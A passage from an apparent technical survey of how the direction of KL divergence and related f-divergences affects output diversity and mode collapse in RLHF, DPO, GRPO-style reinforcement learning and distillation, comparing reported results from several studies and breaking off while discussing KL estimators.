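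The experiment also shows that narrowing doesn't require typicality bias. Dierking and colleagues trained toward each side of every dimension, and the default collapsed every time, even when the original model tended toward the opposite side.

Their proposed remedy adds a second penalty, on the mix of perspectives. The developer chooses a target mix q, and training penalizes KL(policy's mix ‖ q). At the optimum, each perspective's share is proportional to

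(share under ordinary RLHF)^(1 − a) × (target share)^a,

where a lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the strength of the new penalty. If ordinary RLHF would give two perspectives 95% and 5% and the target is an even split, a = 0.5 gives 81% and 19%. Within each perspective, the relative probabilities of answers stay as they were. The new penalty is a reverse KL, yet it protects the minority view because its target includes that view. In a preliminary test with two settings, the method moved one dimension closer to its target mix while an ordinary reward narrowed another.

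### Where typicality bias fits in the training sequence

Typicality bias can act only where training uses preferences, so it cannot explain the diversity lost during SFT. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests of poems from the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 checkpoints, diversity with direct requests fell from 45.4 for the base model to 20.8 after SFT and 10.8 after DPO, so 71% of the loss came before any preference training. Verbalized sampling kept diversity at around 30 after both stages, about two-thirds of the base level.

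Nik Khah and Bahreini found a similar pattern in the predictability of stories, which they measured with a base model from the other family. Compared with stories generated before SFT, Zephyr's were 24.9% less surprising per token after SFT and 24.0% less surprising after DPO. For OLMo-2, the figures were 9.2% and 7.0%. The stories therefore became slightly less predictable at DPO, when a strong preference for typical text should have made them more predictable. However, this measure scores each story separately, so a model could repeat itself more across stories while each one stays equally predictable.

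Typicality bias also doesn't explain diversity loss during training with verifiable rewards, because an automatic check doesn't reward familiar wording. For example, it doesn't explain why Olmo's Instruct version lost variety among correct GSM8K solutions during reinforcement learning.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite typicality bias as a root cause of collapse, and the abstract for the ICML 2026 version of *Verbalized Sampling* still gives it a central role. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that in RLHF and DPO the bias supplements divergence theory by giving one reason why equally good answers receive different rewards. The KL-regularized optimum determines how much that difference matters.

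## How much diversity do forward KL and other divergences restore?

The mode-seeking account predicts that replacing reverse KL with forward KL will restore diversity. Researchers have tested forward KL, and divergences between forward and reverse KL, in both preference optimization and reinforcement learning. The results conflict, and the experiments with the largest diversity gains also changed which answers the model trained on.

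### What each divergence charges for a missing answer

Forward and reverse KL both belong to the f-divergences, a family that compares two distributions through the ratio of their probabilities. For a trained policy π and a reference policy π₀,

D(π, π₀) = Σ π₀(y) f(u(y)), where u(y) = π(y) / π₀(y).

The function f is convex and f(1) = 0, so the divergence is zero when the policies agree. Each choice of f gives a different divergence:

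- Reverse KL has f(u) = u log u.
- Forward KL has f(u) = −log u.
- Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL from each of the two distributions to their midpoint, has f(u) = ½[u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2)].
- The alpha-divergence has a parameter, written here as a, and f(u) = [u^(1−a) − (1−a)u − a] / [a(a−1)]. It approaches reverse KL as a goes to 0 and forward KL as a goes to 1.

In the lighthouse example, suppose the child's letter makes up 10% of the reference policy's answers. Training then makes it rarer and scales up everything else in proportion. The total divergence from the reference policy is:

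| Letter's share after training | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon | Alpha, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.071 | 0.14 | 0.022 | 0.10 |
| 0.1% | 0.100 | 0.37 | 0.033 | 0.17 |
| 0.001% | 0.105 | 0.83 | 0.036 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.105 | infinite | 0.036 | 0.21 |

A developer can rescale any column by changing the penalty's weight, so the growth down each column matters more than the size of its values. Between the first and third rows, forward KL grows almost sixfold, while reverse KL grows by about 50%. Jensen–Shannon grows by about 60%, so it behaves much more like reverse KL here, although *The Choice of Divergence* groups it with forward KL as mass-covering.

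These different prices need not lead to different optima. If training maximizes average reward minus β times an f-divergence, the optimum satisfies

β f′(u(y)) = R(y) − λ,

where f′ is the derivative of f and λ is the same for every answer to the prompt. For all the divergences in the table, f′ takes each value only once, so two answers with equal rewards must have the same u. The earlier result for forward and reverse KL therefore holds for all of them: with a verifiable reward, switching among these penalties cannot make the optimum more varied among correct answers. Any gain there has to come from how training proceeds, from the limits of the network, or from the data.

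### A trade-off in preference optimization

*Beyond Reverse KL* introduced f-DPO in 2023. Ordinary DPO treats β log u as an answer's implied reward. f-DPO replaces log u with f′(u), so the loss for a pair is

−log σ(β f′(u of chosen) − β f′(u of rejected)),

where σ is the logistic function. For forward KL, f′(u) is −1/u.

The main comparison used Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, and a public dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless conversation. Each trained model generated 25 answers per prompt.

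| Divergence | Accuracy | Entropy | Distinct two-token runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.159 |
| Alpha, a = 0.3 | 59.8% | 12.85 | 0.199 |
| Alpha, a = 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.206 |
| Alpha, a = 0.7 | 57.4% | 12.98 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.210 |

Forward KL gave the most varied wording and reverse KL the best alignment accuracy. This accuracy is apparently the share of pairs in which the model ranks the chosen answer above the rejected one. If so, guessing would score 50%, and the forward-KL model had learned very little about the preferences. Some of its extra variety may be due to the model having changed less. A fairer test would have tuned β separately for each divergence until the accuracies matched. Jensen–Shannon was close to reverse KL on every measure, as its penalty for a missing answer would suggest.

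The comparison has no diversity score for the model before preference training, so it cannot show how much of any lost diversity each divergence restored. It also measures only wording and token uncertainty, not variety of meaning.

Forward KL also caused problems in reinforcement learning. When *Beyond Reverse KL* subtracted forward KL or Jensen–Shannon from the reward in PPO, training became unstable because these penalties ranged much more widely than reverse KL. Moving the penalty into a separate loss term worked better. *The Choice of Divergence* describes f-PO (2025), a later method for preference data, as also replacing DPO's reverse KL with a general f-divergence. Both methods learn from fixed pairs of answers, so their results don't measure what happens when a model repeatedly trains on its own samples.

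### Forward KL as rehearsal

*The Choice of Divergence* proposes DPH-RL (Diversity-Preserving Hybrid RL) and reports the most extensive test with verifiable rewards. Before training, the starting model answers every prompt eight times. Prompts it nearly always gets right go into a rehearsal set, each with a correct answer the model wrote, and the rest go into an exploration set. The cutoff was six correct answers out of eight for Llama models and seven for Qwen.

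The model trains on exploration prompts using the reward with no KL penalty, and on rehearsal prompts using only a divergence calculated on the stored answers. For a stored answer y, the forward-KL term equals the SFT loss, −log π(y), plus a constant. The forward-KL version of DPH-RL therefore combines reinforcement learning on hard problems with SFT on the model's own correct answers to easy ones. An appendix also notes this connection and describes the method as a kind of experience replay, in which a model keeps training on stored examples of earlier behavior.

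This makes the method partly a data intervention. The reverse-KL baseline had no stored answers. It applied the reward to every prompt and calculated its penalty on fresh samples from the policy. A difference between the two runs could come from the KL direction, the source of the samples, the filtering for correctness or the division of the prompts.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on either mathematics or Bird, a set of questions answered by writing SQL database queries. Spider is another SQL test. The mathematics rows average pass@k over six or seven tests, with k between 8 and 64. The share recovered is the gain over reverse KL divided by the drop from the starting model to reverse KL.

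| Training and test | Starting model | GRPO, no penalty | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon | Recovered by forward KL | Recovered by Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL, tested on Bird (pass@16) | 75.0 | 67.7 | 71.8 | 71.6 | 72.4 | −6% | 19% |
| SQL, tested on Spider (pass@16) | 93.2 | 80.6 | 80.6 | 85.7 | 84.1 | 40% | 28% |
| SQL, tested on mathematics | 60.4 | 52.4 | 48.5 | 61.0 | 60.2 | 105% | 99% |
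| Mathematics, tested on mathematics | 55.1 | 51.8 | 49.6 | 54.4 | 54.2 | 89% | 85% |

The starting model had already gone through instruction tuning, so these shares concern only the loss during reinforcement learning.

The gains did not lower single-attempt accuracy. On Bird, the model's most probable answer was right 60.0% of the time with reverse KL, 60.4% with forward KL and 62.8% with Jensen–Shannon. On Spider, the figures were 71.0%, 77.4% and 76.0%.

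Forward KL recovered nothing on Bird at pass@16, even though Bird is the test closest to the training data. With up to 256 samples per question, both DPH-RL versions did score higher than reverse KL. The recovery was nearly complete when a model trained on SQL was tested on mathematics. Part of that is probably retained skill rather than retained variety, because forgetting some mathematics also lowers a model's pass@k. Without single-attempt scores for those tests, the two effects are hard to separate.

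The 89% in the last row also depends on very few problems. Forward KL's average lead over reverse KL was 4.8 points, and 3.6 of those points came from solving six more problems on AMC 2023 and three more on AIME 2025, two small competition tests.

Results from two other models provide little evidence on whether the direction of the KL divergence matters. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had no average loss in pass@k to recover, since its pass@k rose from 65.4 before training to 68.0 even with reverse KL. It reached 70.4 with forward KL and 70.7 with Jensen–Shannon. The paper reports no reverse-KL run for a 32-billion-parameter SQL model, so the two directions can't be compared there.

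### Data, shape and strength inside DPH-RL

Several further runs help separate the effects. One set kept the Jensen–Shannon divergence and varied the rehearsal data:

| Rehearsal data | Bird, single attempt | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, single attempt | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,248 prompts solved at least 6 times out of 8 | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |
| 692 prompts solved 8 times out of 8, with all eight answers stored | 61.4 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 87.2 |
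| All 8,958 prompts, used for both rehearsal and reward | 57.4 | 76.6 | 71.8 | 90.3 |

Changing the rehearsal data while keeping the same divergence moved pass@16 on Spider by 6.2 points, more than the 5.1-point gap between reverse and forward KL in the main comparison. Rehearsing every prompt recovered 77% of the pass@16 lost under reverse KL on Spider and raised pass@16 on Bird above the starting model's. However, single-attempt accuracy on Bird fell below that of GRPO with no penalty (58.5%).

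The alpha-divergence runs are better evidence about the effect of KL's direction, because they used the same rehearsal set and penalty weight as the forward-KL run. The model kept more coverage as the divergence got closer to forward KL. Pass@16 on Spider was 80.1, 82.5 and 83.6 at alpha values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and 85.7 with forward KL. On Bird, the corresponding scores were 69.1, 69.8, 70.4 and 71.6.

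Even at equal weights, the divergences differ in strength. When a stored answer's probability has changed by a factor u, its term in the loss pulls its log-probability upward with strength −u f′(u), where f is the function that defines the divergence. For forward KL, this pull is always 1. If the answer has become a hundred times less likely, the pull is 0.18 for the alpha-divergence at a = 0.5 and only 0.02 for Jensen–Shannon. Some of the advantage of higher values of a may therefore come from a stronger pull, which a larger weight could also provide. Weight clearly matters, since raising it from 0.01 to 0.2 increased Jensen–Shannon's pass@16 from 68.1 to 72.4 on Bird and from 80.8 to 84.1 on Spider.

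The reverse-KL run used a weight of 0.01. *The Choice of Divergence* justifies this by showing that accuracy falls when the weight exceeds 0.02. The choice is sensible for accuracy, but the main table compares reverse KL at one setting with methods that were less restricted in how much coverage they could preserve.

A small experiment on solution styles looks closer to the two-peaked textbook example. It began with a model built to write SQL solutions in five styles, which the researchers identified from how each answer opened. After training, the model answered each question 32 times. Most answers had the same style with reverse KL, while several styles remained in use with forward KL. The published plot doesn't give the scores needed to calculate what share of the lost diversity forward KL recovered, nor does it give each style's accuracy. If all five styles were equally accurate, the reverse-KL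 optimum would have kept them in their original proportions, so the collapse must have come from training, but if one style was more accurate, the optimum itself favored it.

### When reverse KL does better

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite on mathematics in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*. Their method changes GRPO so that each token's advantage includes the KL penalty for that token and all later tokens, because an early choice affects which choices the model faces later. They compared forward and reverse KL within this method on Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

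With one standard estimator of KL, the pass@16 scores average out as follows over six mathematics tests:

| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Average pass@16 |
|---|---|
| Before training | 36.2 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 49.5 |
| Reverse KL | 52.4 |
| Forward KL | 47.8 |

Reverse KL did better on five of the six tests, all but AIME 2025. Forward KL did worse on average than no penalty. Yao and colleagues suggest it kept entropy higher than is useful for mathematical reasoning. Every trained model had a much higher pass@16 than the base model, so on this measure there was no lost diversity to recover.

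The result depends on the implementation. When Yao and colleagues subtracted an average KL value from the penalty, the averages fell to 47.9 for reverse KL and 46.4 for forward KL, which narrowed the gap between them from 4.6 points to 1.5.

Much of the conflict with DPH-RL may come from how the two methods sample answers. Forward KL is an average over the reference policy's answers, but Yao and colleagues estimate it from the trained policy's answers, reweighted by the ratio of the two probabilities. Once the policy has almost stopped producing an answer, that answer rarely appears in a batch, and the estimated penalty does nothing to bring it back. DPH-RL uses the same divergence, but it stores such answers before training and keeps presenting them to the policy.

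*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a result in favor of forward KL with a different target. They found that GRPO gradually suppresses words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "however", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Their method copies the policy's current distribution over next tokens, removes every token whose probability is below 2% of the top token's, and rescales the rest. It then penalizes forward KL from this filtered copy to the policy. The penalty applies only where the policy sampled a rare token that survived the filter and the answer had a below-average reward.

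On Qwen3-14B-Base, this method reached an average accuracy of 60.2% on five mathematics tests, compared with 57.4% for GRPO under the same sampling scheme. In a separate comparison, which Huang and colleagues report only as a plot, forward KL clearly outperformed reverse KL. They argue that reverse KL makes the policy match a rough target too closely, while forward KL only penalizes it for dropping plausible tokens. Reverse KL to the filtered copy is also infinite, as with Dymetman's filtered model, unless the implementation replaces the copy's zero probabilities.

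The comparison measures accuracy and has no pass@k scores, so it doesn't show what share of diversity was recovered either. It does show that protecting rare tokens indiscriminately can reduce accuracy. When Huang and colleagues removed the filter, entropy rose sharply and accuracy collapsed. Adding a plain entropy bonus to GRPO lowered average accuracy from 57.4% to 50.4%. Huang and colleagues favor the opposite direction of KL from Yao and colleagues, but these failures make it more plausible that forward KL can preserve too much entropy when nothing separates useful alternatives from noise.

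### Changing the target or the weights

Another way to preserve variety is to change the target distribution. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski et al., 2025) trains toward the filtered model that Dymetman analyzed, which removes wrong answers and keeps the original proportions among correct ones. It uses alpha-divergences, which, unlike reverse KL, stay finite for α between 0 and 1 even if the policy makes mistakes. If a network cannot reproduce the filtered model, a low α favors correctness and a high α favors coverage. In Dymetman's toy example, reverse KL led to one memorized sequence and forward KL to many wrong answers, so a developer might want a divergence between the two.

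Li and colleagues propose DMPO (Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization) in place of ordinary GRPO. Its target applies only within a group of sampled answers and gives each answer a share proportional to the exponential of its reward divided by a temperature. Training penalizes the squared difference between these shares and a second set that represents the policy.

Li and colleagues present this as an approximation to forward KL, but the resemblance is limited. Unlike forward KL, a squared difference is the same in both directions. The group also contains only answers that the current policy produced, so the target lacks any kind of answer that the policy no longer produces.

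The policy's shares also depend on the average log-probability per token, not on the probability of the whole answer, so a nearly even target can require a very narrow policy. For two 400-token answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the target at a temperature of 1 makes the better one only 1.1 times as common. To match that exactly, the policy needs an average log-probability gap of 0.1 per token, or 40 over the whole answer, which makes the better answer about 10¹⁷ times as probable.

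DMPO's reported gains are in solution quality, not variety. On hard optimization problems in text form, such as finding a short route through many cities, its solution quality averaged 43.9% of a reference solver's, compared with 40.1% for GRPO and 14.6% for the starting model. Average accuracy on mathematics rose from 42.5% with GRPO to 44.5%. Li and colleagues infer from such scores that DMPO prevents mode collapse, but their main comparisons don't include pass@k or a direct measure of variety, and DMPO's entropy was lower than GRPO's. On the version of the optimization problems with images, replacing the squared difference with Jensen–Shannon divergence gave a quality of 38.6%, almost the same as GRPO's 38.4% and well below the full method's 43.1%. Li and colleagues also credit Jensen–Shannon divergence with preventing collapse, so it should have produced more of the gain if coverage were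 the explanation.

Slocum and co-authors (2025) leave the direction of KL alone in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* and give separate weights to its two parts, β₁ for the entropy bonus and β₂ for the cross-entropy term, which favors answers that the reference policy finds probable. The optimum is then proportional to

π₀(y)^(β₂/β₁) × exp(R(y)/β₁).

Lowering only the cross-entropy weight changes the ratio between equally good answers, which switching among f-divergence penalties cannot do. In the earlier example with correct answers A and B, ordinary reverse KL at β = 0.1 leaves them at 80% and 20%. Halving the cross-entropy weight to 0.05 moves them to 67% and 33%, while the wrong answer stays below 0.01%.

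However, the same power of ½ applies to every answer. If the reference policy makes one answer 10,000 times less likely than another with equal reward, that answer becomes only 100 times less likely, whether it is an original idea or garbled text that happens to pass the check.

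## Does KL direction control diversity in distillation?

Distillation isolates the effect of KL direction better than reinforcement learning, where switching the direction of the KL penalty also changes the optimum and often the answers that the model trains on. In distillation, the student learns to reproduce a teacher's token probabilities without a reward, so researchers know the exact target and how varied it is. Forward KL is KL(teacher ‖ student), and reverse KL is KL(student ‖ teacher).

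Recent experiments support the mode-seeking account on token entropy, which is higher in students trained with forward KL than in students trained with reverse KL. The effect on pass@k is much smaller and less consistent.

### Who writes the training text

Distillation compares the student with the teacher at each token, given the text so far, which either model can write. If developers define KL over complete answers, its direction determines which model writes the text, because forward KL averages over the teacher's answers and reverse KL averages over the student's. Many methods therefore pair forward KL with the teacher's text or reverse KL with the student's. On-policy distillation usually pairs reverse KL with the student's text. If a student trained this way gives less varied answers, either the direction of KL or the source of the text could be responsible.

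Two methods from 2023 shaped this practice. MiniLLM minimized reverse KL over complete answers written by the small student model, so that the student would not use its capacity on the teacher's many rare variants. Generalized knowledge distillation let developers choose the divergence separately from the mix of teacher-written and student-written training text.

Most current implementations, with rare exceptions such as MiniLLM, also treat the student's text as fixed when they calculate an update, which leaves out how a change in one token affects everything written after it. Ordinary on-policy distillation therefore follows the gradient of reverse KL at each token but not the full gradient over complete answers.

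### Why the direction need not matter

Wu and colleagues' objection applies directly here. If the student can set every token's probability freely, forward and reverse KL both reach their minimum only when the student's distribution equals the teacher's.

Wu and colleagues trace the differences seen in practice to the early part of training, when forward KL concentrates on the head of the teacher's distribution (its common tokens) and reverse KL concentrates on the tail (its rare ones). The derivatives of the two losses explain how this happens. Take three tokens, where the teacher gives A 60% and the student gives it 50%. The student misjudges the rare token C by a factor of 100, and B has the remaining probability. One gradient step of size 1 changes C's logit as follows:

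| Teacher's probability for C | Student's probability for C | Change under forward KL | Change under reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | −0.0099 | −0.046 |
| 1% | 0.01% | +0.0099 | +0.0005 |

When the student gives a rare token too much probability, reverse KL pushes it down almost five times as hard as forward KL, because its derivative contains the logarithm of the probability ratio. When the student gives a rare token too little, reverse KL barely raises it, because the derivative is also multiplied by the student's own probability. Both effects move probability toward common tokens in the short run. This reconciles Wu and colleagues' account with *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, which says reverse KL concentrates learning on the dominant modes and warns that the loss can stay low while the match on other tokens remains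 poor. In *Don't Ignore the Tail*, Dasgupta, Cohn and Baldwin (2026) point out that the teacher's most probable tokens also tend to dominate the standard forward KL loss, which reduces the influence of informative but less probable ones.

Close to the teacher, the distinction disappears. With p for the teacher and q for the student, the gradient of reverse KL is

Σ q(j) log[q(j)/p(j)] ∇log q(j).

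When q(j)/p(j) is near 1, its logarithm is approximately 1 − p(j)/q(j). The constant 1 contributes nothing because probabilities sum to one, leaving −Σ p(j) ∇log q(j), the gradient of forward KL. The approximation holds only if the ratio is near 1 for every token. A small average KL doesn't guarantee this, because the probabilities of rare tokens can be off by a large factor while hardly affecting the average.

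The direction can matter if the student starts far from the teacher or is too small to match it. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) compared the two directions using a teacher with 1.82 billion parameters and a student with 546 million. The student's cross-entropy on text was 2.42 with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse KL. Cross-entropy measures how well the student predicts text, so these results don't show which direction produces more varied answers. The measure also favors forward KL, whose loss is itself a cross-entropy.

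Which KL direction produces better answers also depends on the distillation temperature. *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation* (Luong and Chen, 2026) reports that reverse KL does better on instruction-following tests at a temperature of 1, and forward KL does better at higher temperatures. Raising the temperature flattens the teacher's distribution, which gives forward KL much more information about the less probable tokens but mostly rescales the gradients of reverse KL.

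### When reverse KL raises entropy

The most detailed analysis of entropy comes from Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*. For forward KL they prove an exact result. Suppose training has reached a point where small changes to the parameters no longer lower the loss. Multiplying all the student's logits by a number slightly above 1 is one such change. Its effect on the loss is zero only if the student's average log-probability is the same over its own tokens as over the teacher's. It follows that, averaged over contexts,

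student's entropy = teacher's entropy + KL(teacher ‖ student).

A student that can't match its teacher is therefore more uncertain than the teacher, by exactly the remaining forward KL.

The same identity applies to pretraining and SFT, with the source of the training text as the teacher. It predicts that a converged model's average entropy equals its training loss. Zucchet and Linderman found that this held closely for OLMo 2 and Pythia models. They also found that SFT lowered OLMo 2's entropy, even though SFT minimizes forward KL. The two findings are compatible because forward KL raises entropy relative to the target, and the SFT data already had low entropy.

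Reverse KL has no comparable guarantee. It rewards entropy in the student but penalizes tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability, and which effect is stronger depends on what the student cannot represent.

A small example produces both outcomes. Suppose a student model can't distinguish two contexts, so it must use the same probabilities for both. The arithmetic mean of the two teacher distributions minimizes forward KL, while their geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one, minimizes reverse KL.

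| Teacher, first context (A, B, C) | Teacher, second context (A, B, C) | Teacher's entropy | Forward-KL student | Reverse-KL student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 49%, 1% | 50%, 1%, 49% | 0.74 | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 10%, 80%, 10% | 0.64 | 0.95 | 1.01 |

In the first row, A is acceptable in both contexts, while B and C are each nearly ruled out in one of them. The reverse-KL student puts 78% of its probability on A and is less varied than its teacher. In the second row, no token suits both contexts, so the reverse-KL student spreads its probability and is more varied than the teacher and slightly more varied than the forward-KL student.

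Zucchet and Linderman found the same reversal in a larger toy model, with a vocabulary of 64 tokens and a student that maps a random list of 128 numbers for each context to token probabilities. Reverse KL lowered entropy at first, but raised it once there were too many contexts to fit or the teacher's probabilities were too spread out. For a nearly uniform teacher they derive the size of the increase:

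student's entropy − teacher's entropy ≈ (1 − h/n) × (maximum entropy − teacher's entropy),

where h is the length of each list and n is the number of contexts. With h = 128 and n = 2,048, the student's entropy moves 94% of the way from the teacher's to the maximum. The student can reproduce only a sixteenth of the teacher's random preferences, and the rest average out. In this limit the formula is the same for both directions.

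We can't tell from the toy model where a real language model would cross over. In their experiments with real models, Zucchet and Linderman never saw reverse KL raise average entropy, though they expect it to do so in some contexts.

### Direction and text source varied separately

Zucchet and Linderman next turned to real models, training Qwen3-0.6B-Base on mathematics problems with forward or reverse KL, on text from the teacher or from the student. The teachers were instruction-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They tested every combination in twelve runs of 800 steps, each starting from the same base student and using a single random seed.

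Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, with every teacher and both sources of text. Training on the student's own text gave higher entropy than training on the teacher's, but this effect was only a third to half as large. So on-policy distillation's low entropy comes mainly from reverse KL, and sampling from the student slightly offsets the drop. Teacher size had little effect, probably because the three teachers were distilled from the same larger models.

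A student's entropy can also change because the student starts writing different text. To control for this, Zucchet and Linderman measured entropy again on a fixed set of teacher answers. Forward KL still raised entropy, and reverse KL still lowered it.

When the researchers sampled at temperature 1 during training, forward KL reduced accuracy on MATH500, particularly on the student's own text. At temperature 0.6, all twelve students scored between 43.0% and 46.3%, compared with 42.9% for the base student. Much of forward KL's apparent loss of accuracy therefore probably came from its higher entropy, which makes a wrong token more likely somewhere in a long solution. A lower sampling temperature can offset this effect.

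### Higher entropy, similar pass@k

An earlier study, *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026), used the same four combinations and also measured pass@k. It distilled 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models into the same 0.6-billion-parameter student, training on either the first 128 tokens of each answer or up to 4,096 tokens. It tested the students on GSM8K, MATH500, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024, with three or five samples per problem.

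Reverse KL again gave lower entropy than forward KL, and the source of the text had little effect on entropy. Reverse KL also gave higher single-attempt accuracy, by an average of 3.7 points after short training and 1.2 points after long training. Its average pass@k was 0.2 points higher after short training but 1.4 points lower after long training. The largest gaps after long training were 5 points on AMC 2023, or two problems.

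Changing the length of training did at least as much for pass@k as changing the direction. Zhao and colleagues tried a schedule that starts with short answers and lengthens them only while the student's entropy stays above a threshold. The table gives average pass@k for students that trained on their own text:

| Teacher | Forward KL, 4,096 tokens | Reverse KL, 4,096 tokens | Reverse KL, gradual lengthening |
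|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 50.0 | 48.3 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.8 | 49.2 | 51.8 |

The reverse-KL students with long training also wrote answers of almost 8,192 tokens, the limit for the test, even on school mathematics. A model that keeps writing after it has solved such a problem is probably repeating itself, and repeated text is easy to predict, so some of the fall in average entropy may come from repetition rather than less varied solutions. Gradual lengthening brought the average answer length down to about 2,700 tokens.

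Forward KL had a clearer advantage as preparation for reinforcement learning. After long training on its own text with the 4-billion-parameter teacher, the reverse-KL student began GRPO at about 45% on MATH500 and fell to 36%, while the forward-KL student began at about 40% and rose to 45%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the forward-KL student's higher entropy, which leaves it more room to explore.

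### Adding forward KL where the teacher is uncertain

If reverse KL makes a student lose the teacher's alternative next tokens, the student should lose the most where the teacher has several. Jin, Min and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, with Qwen3-8B as the teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student. In answers to AIME problems, 18.5% of the teacher's tokens had an entropy of at least 1, compared with 6.8% of the student's after ordinary on-policy distillation with reverse KL. Each model wrote its own answers, and the paper reports no figure for the student before distillation, so the gap doesn't measure how much entropy reverse KL removed.

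The method keeps reverse KL at every token and adds forward KL at the tokens where the teacher's entropy is above 0.8, about 15 to 20% of the total. The forward-KL term uses only the teacher's 16 most probable tokens, so the student doesn't have to learn the noise in the tail of the teacher's distribution. Compared with ordinary on-policy distillation, the method raised average pass@8 over six mathematics tests by 1.4 points for a student with 0.6 billion parameters, 2.4 points for one with 1.7 billion and 5.1 points for one with 4 billion.

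Further runs with the 1.7-billion-parameter student help identify which part of the method matters. Averaged over MATH500, AMC 2023 and two years of AIME, they scored as follows:

| Loss on the student's own text | Single-attempt accuracy | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL only | 30.4 | 47.9 |
| Forward KL only | 30.0 | 47.3 |
| Reverse KL plus an entropy bonus | 30.2 | 49.4 |
| Reverse KL, plus forward KL at random tokens | 29.4 | 46.4 |
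| Reverse KL, plus forward KL at every token | 30.2 | 51.1 |
| Reverse KL, plus forward KL at uncertain tokens | 31.7 | 50.7 |

Replacing reverse KL with forward KL did not raise pass@8. Adding forward KL to reverse KL did raise it when forward KL was added at every token or only at uncertain tokens, but not when it was added at random tokens. Compared with adding it at every token, adding it only at uncertain tokens improved single-attempt accuracy but not pass@8. One AIME problem moves these averages by 0.8 points, so the small differences are weak evidence.

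The most informative comparison is with the entropy bonus, which kept the student's average entropy about as high as the full method did. But where the teacher was uncertain, the student's forward KL from the teacher remained higher than with the full method. The student's entropy was at the wrong positions or spread over the wrong tokens. A student can therefore match a target level of entropy without learning the teacher's alternative tokens.

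Jin and colleagues blame noisy training signals, as well as mode-seeking, for the loss of diversity. In a toy run with 80 tokens, the student learned from one sampled token at a time and could sample only its own ten most probable tokens. The student's most probable token changed about 7 times with a sharply peaked teacher and 84 times with a spread-out one. This instability comes from sampling and the ten-token limit, so it would not appear in the exact optimum.

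### When the teacher changes with the student

In self-distillation, the teacher is the student with extra information in its prompt, such as a correct solution. Including a solution makes the teacher's output less varied. Because each new teacher derives from the current student, any loss of entropy in the student carries over to the next teacher.

Zucchet and Linderman tested this on chemistry questions with Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter Instruct model. Entropy collapsed with reverse KL. With a divergence halfway between forward and reverse KL, entropy did not collapse when the teacher was a slowly updated average of past students, but it did when the teacher was the current student. Reverse KL was therefore enough to cause collapse in this setup but not necessary, since the fast feedback loop from using the current student as the teacher also caused it.

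The choice of divergence also affects how gradually developers can adjust entropy. In the toy model, moving from forward toward reverse KL lowered entropy smoothly early in training but abruptly at convergence. A longer self-distillation run on GSM8K was consistent with an abrupt drop. Forward KL ended with entropy well above the model's starting level, while every mixture tested, including one only a quarter of the way to reverse KL, ended below it.

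### From token entropy to collapse

Distillation gives the mode-seeking account its best support so far. When the teacher is fixed and the student doesn't fully match it, changing the direction of KL changes token entropy as the account predicts, and two studies found this regardless of who wrote the training text. These results support the account for imperfect imitation, as when one bell curve is fitted to two peaks, but they don't show that the optimum of reverse KL is always narrow.

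It is much harder to infer the variety of whole answers from token entropy, which rises when a student varies its wording even if every solution uses the same method. The measured change also depends on how researchers average entropy. Zucchet and Linderman pool all tokens, which gives long answers more weight, and they note that averaging within each answer first can reverse the sign of a change. Pass@k comes closer to measuring useful variety, and KL direction made little difference to it in Zhao and colleagues' short runs or in Jin and colleagues' direct comparison.

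Other stages of post-training lack the fixed, varied teacher that makes distillation a clean test of KL direction. SFT minimizes forward KL and still lowers entropy when its data is narrow. In RLHF, the reward changes the target, and the policy starts as a copy of the reference policy. Near that point, forward and reverse KL penalties have the same gradient to first order, so the direction can matter only after the reward has moved some probabilities far from their starting values.

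## Do RLHF and GRPO implementations optimize the KL they report?

The mode-seeking account is about exact reverse KL, which training code rarely computes. Reverse KL between two language models is a sum over every possible answer, so developers estimate it from the tokens the policy generates. An estimate can be correct on average and still have the wrong gradient. GRPO's usual KL term, for example, estimates reverse KL, but its gradient is that of forward KL at each token.

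### Three estimates of reverse KL

For a sampled token, let r be its probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the trained policy. The three standard estimates are

k1 = −log r,

k2 = ½ (log r)²,

k3 = r − 1 − log r.

The first, k1, comes from the definition of reverse KL, so its average over the policy's own samples is correct. But it is negative for any token to which the reference policy assigns a higher probability than the trained policy does. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) notes that the estimate is notoriously noisy and can be negative, although the true KL never is.

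The low-noise alternatives come from a blog post by Schulman (2020), *Approximating KL Divergence*. The average of k2 differs slightly from the true KL, while k3 has the correct average because it only adds r − 1 to k1, and r averages 1 over the policy's samples. k3 is also never negative.

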